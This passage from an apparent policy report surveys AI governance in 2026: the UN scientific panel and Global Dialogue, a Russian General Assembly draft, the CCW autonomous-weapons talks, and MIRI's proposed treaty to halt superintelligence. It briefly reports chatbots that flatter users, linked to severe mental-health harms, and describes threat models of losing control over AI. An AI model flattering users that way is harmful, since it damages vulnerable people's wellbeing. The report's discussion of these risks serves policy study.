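Four people out of 40 can't dominate a report. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't judge what effect they have. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes such forms in a searchable database. The panel named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation built on technology wealth, but did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel's secretariat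 sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy goals, an arrangement that governments had wanted to avoid, according to Oweke.

### The preliminary report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise the main findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users. It described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may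 be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. The panel also has no power to set rules or enforce standards (UNRIC, *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*). Guterres drew a conclusion himself at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

For researchers, the panel is a different kind of route from the ones in Strasbourg or Brussels. Its members can't propose treaty text, but they can decide which dangers governments read about first. Tucker and colleagues think the members have already done so. They complain that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treated the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems more thinly. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.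 They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

A reasonable defence of the emphasis is that many governments already have laws on discrimination and privacy, while few have any on the loss of control over AI. But the panel would have to make that argument openly. The critics also object that the panel warned about safety assessments by developers and then relied on evidence from developers, and from people close to them, for its own claims about capabilities. That reliance is partly a result of the panel's mandate, which only allows it to synthesise existing research, but the panel could say more about where each figure comes from.

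Disagreement inside the panel is also hard to see. The report presents a broad consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point". Morse and colleagues had recommended that the annual report include every credible position on an issue, partly so that governments could see how uncertain the science was. Tucker and colleagues now ask for something similar, and for a published method for reaching conclusions. The panel could make both changes without government permission, and it has until its first full report in 2027 to do so.

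### What 1,500 submissions asked for

The Dialogue was a more open route. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and ran consultations from January 2026. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society groups sent the largest share and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. These contributors were very different from the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

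Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which in UN usage means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Part of this difference comes from the form, so it doesn't prove that governments care less about safety. The form listed seven themes and asked respondents to pick up to four. The themes came from the resolution, so governments had chosen them the year before.

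Both a company that favours voluntary testing and a campaigner who wants to ban certain systems could choose the theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, chose it, citing rapidly growing evidence of harm and the world's reliance on voluntary safety measures (*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an international network on digital rights, also chose it and asked the Dialogue to build on the scientific panel's work (CCG and GNI, 2026). The ranking shows that many people wanted to talk about safety, but not which safety measures they agreed on. Governments from poorer countries may well have wanted both safety and the means to achieve it.

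The consultation doesn't seem to have changed the agenda much. While the portal was still open, the co-chairs circulated a draft note with four proposed clusters of themes, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reported:

- AI's opportunities and implications
- bridging AI divides
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

The meeting in July used the same four. CCG and GNI supported this structure, so it may simply have been a sensible one.

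### The meeting in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total attendance range from over 3,000 to over 4,200. Non-state participants could speak, and they shared a plenary session with governments. The only planned outcome was a co-chairs' summary, so nobody had to negotiate a text.

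Governments were far apart in their official statements. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a blog post by three legal scholars, notes that the developing countries' joint statement and those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI that respects international human rights law. The American delegate talked about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The scholars found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. The most common theme was access to the technology, and they thought the UN could actually deliver on it.

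At least one government brought concrete safety measures. Costa Rica proposed a list of things to finish before the 2027 meeting, according to a transcript from the United Nations. It included:

- shared terms and comparable risk classifications
- incident reports that one country's authorities could send to another's in a compatible form
- methods for evaluating models in several languages
- steps towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates

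These are modest technical measures, and safety researchers have asked for similar ones. There is no evidence showing which outside group, if any, gave Costa Rica the idea.

Companies had another forum that same week, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency had just launched. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other firms. Its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission writes no rules, but executives on it can get to know heads of state without competing with a thousand organisations for a few minutes of speaking time.

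### What survived in the co-chairs' summary

Five civil society coalitions tried to influence the summary before it appeared. On 31 July they published a joint report, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the co-chairs to include bans, which campaigners call red lines, on several uses of AI. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the list covered biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The coalitions also wanted governments to require human-rights impact assessments before systems come into use.

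The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table lists the main requests beside these areas.

| Request | Who made it | In the four areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Governments, as their first choice | An area of its own, with calls for sustained investment and access to technology |
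| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Most other groups, as their first choice | No area of its own; opportunities must be "weighed against" risks |
| Bans on specific uses | Five civil society coalitions | None |
| Human-rights impact assessments | The same coalitions | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
| Compatible incident reports and mutual recognition of tests | Costa Rica | A general reference to "interoperable approaches" |
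| Protection of children | Guterres and others | Named specifically |
| Continuing the process | More than 500 submissions | The UN "offers a distinctive convening platform" |

Safety was one of the four clusters on the agenda, but it is not one of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. Three of the areas correspond fairly closely to the other three clusters, and the fourth is about international cooperation in general. The safety cluster was subtitled "responsible and interoperable approaches", and little of it remains in the fourth area except the reference to interoperability.

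It would be unfair to blame the co-chairs for this, because they were looking for points on which 163 delegations broadly agreed. No ban could have qualified when some governments would not mention human rights. But the summary was the co-chairs' own text, so they could, without anyone's consent, have described a proposal that had wide support outside government. Consultations like this one have no rule tying a proposal's place in the result to the number of people who ask for it.

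Child protection did best among the measures to reduce harm. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that it was a recurring theme of the summary. Guterres had proposed a pledge on child safety when he opened the meeting, the panel's report had a section on the subject, and hardly any government wants to argue against it. Civil society groups had also raised it in connection with AI in schools. None of the bans had the same combination of a senior sponsor, scientific evidence and no organised opposition.

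The Dialogue may still prove useful to outside groups. Tanner and colleagues report that several experts said in a private discussion soon afterwards that the scientific panel had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate abstract. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, so it has dealt with frontier safety before. The five coalitions have asked the organisers to help participants from poorer countries get visas, to confirm speakers at least two weeks in advance and to find a way to hear from people who can't get a speaking slot. The Assembly has so far authorised only one further session, whereas the panel has a three-year term.

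### The vote in November 2026

In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee, which handles economic questions for the General Assembly. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions.

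On its face the draft was mild. Its title referred to supporting the work of the two bodies, according to Russia's UN mission, quoted by 72news.ru (2026). Its 13 paragraphs affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI and called for wider access to the technology for developing countries. The draft also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its summary presents the text as Moscow wanted it seen.

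The opponents mostly objected to how the draft would affect other talks. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027, before the real discussions had begun. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said that the text lacked consensus. Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing.

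The 79 states that voted for the text were outnumbered by those that voted against or abstained, although Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, said that most delegations had rejected Western attempts at delay. Some of the 79 had reservations. Mexico voted in favour, as did Brazil, China and India, but it asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that the poorest countries would need to take part properly in the second session.

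Non-state proposals are hard to find in the draft. Chumakov said Russia had taken account of suggestions from regional groups of states, according to Life.ru (2026), but he did not mention civil society, companies or researchers. The language on monopolies resembles what many civil society groups say, and the scientific panel had published figures on how concentrated computing power is. But developing countries have made the same complaint for years, so Russia could have included it without a suggestion from an NGO.

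The draft's main safeguard has a clearer origin. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that the draft says human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Assembly used the same formula in a March 2024 resolution proposed by the United States. Russia had therefore copied American wording into a text that the United States voted against. Wording that governments have already accepted is the easiest to reuse in a new resolution, so a phrase that an NGO gets into one text may appear in several later ones. Governments had not accepted wording for any of the specific safety measures from the consultation.

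The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026. The draft needs only more votes in favour than against, so a repeat of the committee's vote would adopt it. It would not bind governments, but it would matter to the panel and the Dialogue because the Assembly created both, and the same majority could later change their instructions, including the rules on who may take part.

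## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so governments discuss AI in weapons elsewhere. Since 2013, campaigners have asked governments for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. This is the longest campaign by non-state actors for an AI-related treaty.

A soldier switches on an autonomous weapon and gives it a description of its targets, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The weapon searches with its sensors and attacks when it finds a match. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target by remote control is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

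### The forum, the campaign and the Red Cross

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties can adopt a new protocol only by consensus, even though each can refuse to join it.

The parties put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. According to the UN (2025), the group's final mandate was to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed the experts to set out what a treaty might contain, but not to decide whether there should be one.

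Campaigners attend as observers, and a few governments can take that access away. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes states that blocked observers at past meetings, refused to confirm the rules of procedure and insisted on informal sessions.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, began in 2013. Ten years later it had more than 250 member organisations from 70 countries, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricts other autonomous weapons.

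The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much the same but has a different standing. The Geneva Conventions give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and governments treat it as an authority on humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. In October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The ICRC (2026) has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly.

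The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has no vote, but its wording reaches the negotiators. On the last day of the September 2025 session, delegations discussed a passage it had drafted on the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons, which are selecting and attacking targets (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Two months later, a group of states wrote in a joint paper that the draft had benefited from the "expert insights" of the ICRC and NGOs (UN, 2025). They didn't specify which sentences the outsiders had improved. Civil society in Strasbourg rarely got such credit in an official document.

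### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Researchers usually credit the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British NGO and founding member of the campaign, which used it in a 2013 paper on British policy. The phrase let governments that disagreed about the technology discuss what they wanted people to keep doing.

If a commander sent a weapon to search a stretch of desert road for ten minutes, after checking that only tanks were there, most people would call that meaningful control. Few would say the same if the commander released the weapon over a city for a week to attack anything that looked like a military vehicle, even though a human switched it on in both cases. In 2016 Article 36 wrote that control required predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability.

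The United States already had its own phrase in a 2012 Defense Department directive, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" can mean very little human involvement for some weapons, such as a ship's defence against incoming missiles. The table shows how the two phrases were used over the course of the talks.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
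| 2012 | US Defense Department | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| 2013 | Article 36 | "Meaningful human control" |
| 2018 | Austria, Brazil and Chile, proposing a treaty | "Meaningful human control" over critical functions |
| 2019 | Principles agreed by the CCW's parties | Human responsibility for decisions to use weapons |
| 2025 | Expert group's debates on the chair's draft | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" |
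| August 2026 | ICRC, describing the chair's draft report | "Human judgement and control" |
| September 2026 | Elements agreed by the expert group | "Control and human judgment" |

The experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used a compromise that combined the American noun with the campaigners' noun. He also wrote a background paper on it, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Delegations then argued about what the compromise meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

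Some governments continued to support the original term, "meaningful human control". The UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* called it a priority for many states. In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation wanted to ban any system that did not allow for meaningful human control or its replacement.

In the final version the experts dropped "context-appropriate" and put judgment before control. On a strict reading, "human" now describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that some of the control may be automatic. But France and Russia both still spoke of human control after the text was agreed, so the new order has not settled whether all control must be human.

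Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is more serious than the loss of the word "meaningful", because these terms overlap heavily with Article 36's 2016 list and covered much of what "meaningful human control" had meant.

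The campaigners still gained a consensus, joined by the United States and Russia, that people must exercise control and judgment if armies are to use these weapons lawfully. The experts also agreed on some measures to put this into practice, which Brazil called a baseline.

Several governments immediately read the principle narrowly. Türkiye said for the record that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to an automatic UN transcript. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise their judgment.

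### What the last week of talks removed

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the experts' report in July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end, according to UNODA. On the evening of 4 September he proposed to "stop the clock", and the experts finished in the early hours of 5 September.

The Red Cross committee had told governments in advance that the most important paragraphs to keep were the ban on systems whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit, the requirements on predictability, and the practical measures for human judgement (ICRC, 2026). The requirements on predictability disappeared. At a meeting the following week, Brazil said that the experts had diluted the language on prohibitions and failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on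 applying human judgement in practice (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

This ban was surprisingly hard to keep, since the paragraph mostly restated existing law, which Russia argues is enough. Türkiye's statement suggests one explanation. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains many of the detailed rules on protecting civilians, and it refused to accept that the experts' text described rules binding on every state. The United States, India and Israel have not joined it either. If these governments let others describe a rule they had declined as settled law, they might find themselves bound by it.

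According to Human Rights Watch, the experts also removed references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and replaced international law in general with humanitarian law alone. This leaves out human-rights law, which matters if police use the same technology. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria, without naming them, complained of "a few delegations" that had proposed fundamental amendments at the last minute.

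Governments also argued about which weapons the text covers. The chair's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in the final session that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals to base it on what a system was designed to do, which would have let a manufacturer avoid the rules by describing its product differently.

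Another distinction is more open to dispute. A weapon may fall outside the definition if soldiers have themselves identified a particular formation and the weapon attacks vehicles within it. It falls within the definition if they give it a class of targets, such as any tank in the area, and it selects which ones to attack. The chair read this explanation into the record, and Colombia wanted any future negotiation to take it into account. The explanation may help later negotiators as the Explanatory Report helps readers of the Council of Europe's convention.

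Supporters of a treaty accepted the weakened text because without it they would have had no agreed text to take to the next stage. Germany said the process could have been derailed in many ways, and Human Rights Watch considered the elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. Mexico argued that the remaining disagreements were a reason to start negotiating, since they showed which problems needed rules.

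### The attempt to open negotiations

Every five years the CCW's parties hold a Review Conference, which can authorise negotiations on a protocol. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the November 2026 conference for negotiations on a binding text and thought one year would be enough for them.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal that closely matched this request. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes the plan. An expert group would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 to negotiate a protocol, and would submit a draft to that year's meeting of the parties. The previous group had met for only ten days a year.

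The seven governments proposed no specific prohibitions, not even the campaign's most important one, a ban on weapons that target people. They offered to build on the elements agreed in September. This was probably sensible, because each ban would have given opponents another reason to refuse the talks. It's hard to say how much of the proposal came from campaigners. Austria and Brazil had wanted a treaty since 2018, but an ICRC adviser presented the initiative as a response to the joint appeal by Guterres and the ICRC's president.

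The United States wanted a slower process, and in September its delegation asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to resist binding rules, protect their veto and avoid a firm deadline.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that diplomats spent hours of the last night on a handful of words. One of those words was "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said afterwards that some delegations had refused to have it in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to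 develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

| | Seven states' proposal | American position in September | Decision of 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | More detailed legal and technical work | "Develop" or "elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal force | Binding | National guidelines preferred | Left open |
| Time | One year, with 25 days of meetings | Several years | Two years |

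The result is much closer to the American position than to the seven states' position. But the experts' task now goes beyond listing elements. They must produce an instrument and may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The process also has a two-year limit, whereas Løvold had feared it would be open-ended.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision to extend the talks a "significant achievement" but admitted that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described it, in effect, as kicking the can down the road in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it "could have been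 much worse". That seems fair because the new mandate gives supporters a text to work on, but a government that refused the word "negotiate" can just as easily refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Campaigners have long wanted to take autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) claimed that the expert group's long mandate was partly meant to keep the issue out of the Assembly. According to Stop Killer Robots, a cross-regional group of states drafted the first Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that year. Later resolutions have called for progressively more.

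| Year | Main request | Votes in committee | Votes in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164 for | 152 for |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York, open to NGOs | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstentions | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions |
| 2025 | That the CCW finish the elements, with a view to negotiations | – | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 for | Still to come when the Review Conference ended |

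The 2024 figures come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the 2025 vote comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The figure of 152 votes in 2023 is less certain because it comes from an online forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

Fewer governments support a treaty than these majorities suggest. A government can vote for a report or for informal talks without wanting new law, and even an "instrument" need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. Reuters reported that around 100 backed binding rules at the Review Conference. In September, Human Rights Watch counted only 76 that had said they were ready to begin negotiations.

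Still, 70 of those 76 are parties to the CCW, which would be enough to use a little-known procedure in the convention. Under Article 8, a state can propose a protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65, he must convene a conference open to every state. Panama suggested exploring this procedure in September, and Stop Killer Robots recommends it if consensus fails.

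The difficulty comes at the end of that procedure, when the conference has to adopt the protocol. Article 8 requires it to do so in the same way that states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore claim a veto over the final text. The procedure would at least get negotiations started, and if opponents then blocked the text, supporters could take a nearly finished treaty to another forum.

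Something similar happened with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at its final conference in March 2013. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Campaigners can also point to two treaties that governments negotiated outside the UN after they were disappointed with the results of the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a complete ban. He did not first ask the major military powers to agree.

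Austria drafted the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the ICRC took part as observers. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but withdrew when the other governments refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. States at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006 would not open negotiations on a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo three months later, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The CCW's parties then tried to agree on a weaker protocol that the large producers might accept. They gave up in 2011, after campaigners and many governments objected that the protocol would legitimise weapons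 the Dublin treaty had just banned.

In both cases governments chose the goal before they opened the talks, so states that disagreed could stay away but could not obstruct. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have threatened for years to start talks the same way. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the CCW that willing states would "move down another path" together with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the parties refused to negotiate. In 2021 the campaign accused a minority, including the United States and Russia, of using consensus to hold the majority "hostage". No government has yet led such talks, as Canada and Norway did, which makes each new threat less frightening.

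### Whether a treaty without the main powers would matter

Many governments doubt that a treaty negotiated outside the current forum would work. Singapore said in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. South Korea wanted every major state in the process, and India, which has its own military ambitions, warned against parallel sets of rules. Russia, which has a veto in the current forum, called other forums counterproductive.

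South Africa's objection carries more weight because South Africa wants a negotiating mandate. It warned that moving the talks out of the CCW would deepen divisions, and said that the CCW brings together states with different security interests. Brazil, which joined the October proposal, also thinks the CCW offers the best path but says it cannot wait indefinitely.

The history of earlier treaties partly supports these doubts. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions, and Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which supporters negotiated through the General Assembly.

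Stop Killer Robots replies that governments that still value international law should make new rules even if others refuse, to protect existing norms and reaffirm that law can deal with new weapons. It adds that starting negotiations matters more than which forum hosts them. The mine treaty gives some support to the case for proceeding without the states that refuse. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and for many years the United States largely avoided using anti-personnel mines although it had not joined.

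Consensus in the CCW doesn't bind the main powers either, which critics of leaving it also tend to overlook. The United States or Russia could bargain for weaker wording in a CCW protocol and then decline to join it. Accepting a weaker text to stay in the CCW would be justified only if they were likely to join the resulting protocol, and Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for any new restrictions.

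Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict by treaty than mines. Many armies had come to see anti-personnel mines as an old weapon they could manage without, but they are now adopting autonomous weapons, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a piloted drone. A ban on mines is also easier to verify. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but the same drone may be autonomous or remotely controlled depending on its software.

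A treaty among willing states would therefore probably do little at first to restrain the main producers. It could still stop its members from buying or exporting the weapons, which might reduce the danger of armed groups obtaining them, a concern the UN human rights office raised before the conference. It would also create a standard that voters and allies could hold other governments to. If the next two years produce only voluntary guidance, the case for leaving the forum will be stronger than it was in 2026, because the forum will have failed to deliver on its main promise.

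### What is known about arms and AI companies

There is much less evidence of company lobbying in the negotiations on autonomous weapons than on the EU's AI Act. Nobody has published anything comparable to the position papers that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta sent to European officials. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked for a report to which the arms industry could submit its views, but this does not show what companies asked for in private.

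Some governments' statements protect commercial interests. Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, insisted in September that the experts' report must not hinder legitimate industrial activities or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. India asked that new rules not impede legitimate research or stigmatise emerging technologies. A manufacturer could have suggested either point, but both governments have defence industries to promote and could easily have thought of it themselves. Companies that sell to a defence ministry also have regular contact with it, so they would not need to lobby in Geneva.

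AI companies have sometimes supported more regulation. In 2017 the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI firms, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, signed an open letter on behalf of their companies asking the CCW to find a way to protect people from autonomous weapons. Military contracts have since become more attractive to the industry. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

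Stop Killer Robots has also started to approach the industry's investors, who can refuse to fund a weapons company without waiting for 128 governments to agree. During the experts' final session, it held a side event for delegates called "In Conversation with Investors".

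## Treaties and red lines drafted outside government

Governments have never opened treaty negotiations on frontier models, but some researchers and campaigners have written proposals for such a treaty, hoping that a government will sponsor them later. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a complete draft. The same year, three other organisations called for "red lines", or limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and left the wording to governments.

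In September 2026, the leaders of about twenty countries issued their own call for control of frontier models. We can compare their text with two that outsiders had published a year earlier.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call on governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect companies to build it before anyone knows how to control its goals, and think human extinction is a plausible result. They argue that a government should act even if it puts the chance of extinction at only 10 percent, because regulators of nuclear power already take strict precautions against risks hundreds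 of times less likely.

The United States and China would lead the agreement because most frontier development takes place there. They would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore want every country to take part. They think the two powers could persuade nearly all of them to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening economic sanctions.

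The main limit is on the amount of computation that goes into training a model:

| Training computation | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | A complete ban |

MIRI would ban training above a compute limit one-tenth as high as the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act, which does not forbid training above its threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models from 2025, each took about four or five times as much training compute as MIRI would allow, though people could keep using existing models. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

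Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a limit on computation isn't enough by itself. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can work on an algorithm with very little equipment, while a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips.

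Verification starts with those chips. The coalition would find existing ones through supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and track new ones as they leave the factory. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips, mainly to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspections.

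Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would have drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would be harmed. Inspections might leak sensitive information. The agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though the researchers think the present course creates more. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

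Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. A government that expects developers to solve the control problem as they go along would find a ban at this level far too strict. But Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models, so a government could support it for those reasons.

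### What a full draft gives diplomats

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's articles address many questions that a treaty has to settle but a list of principles can leave open.

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test a model for that ability, so the treaty also treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A diplomat who dislikes this solution can still see the problem and suggest a different one.

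The treaty also has to settle questions that a principle like "AI must remain under human control" leaves open, such as who can change the limits. The head of a new agency could lower them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. If a government reported a training run and the agency did not reply within thirty days, the run would count as approved. Two thirds of the council could exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

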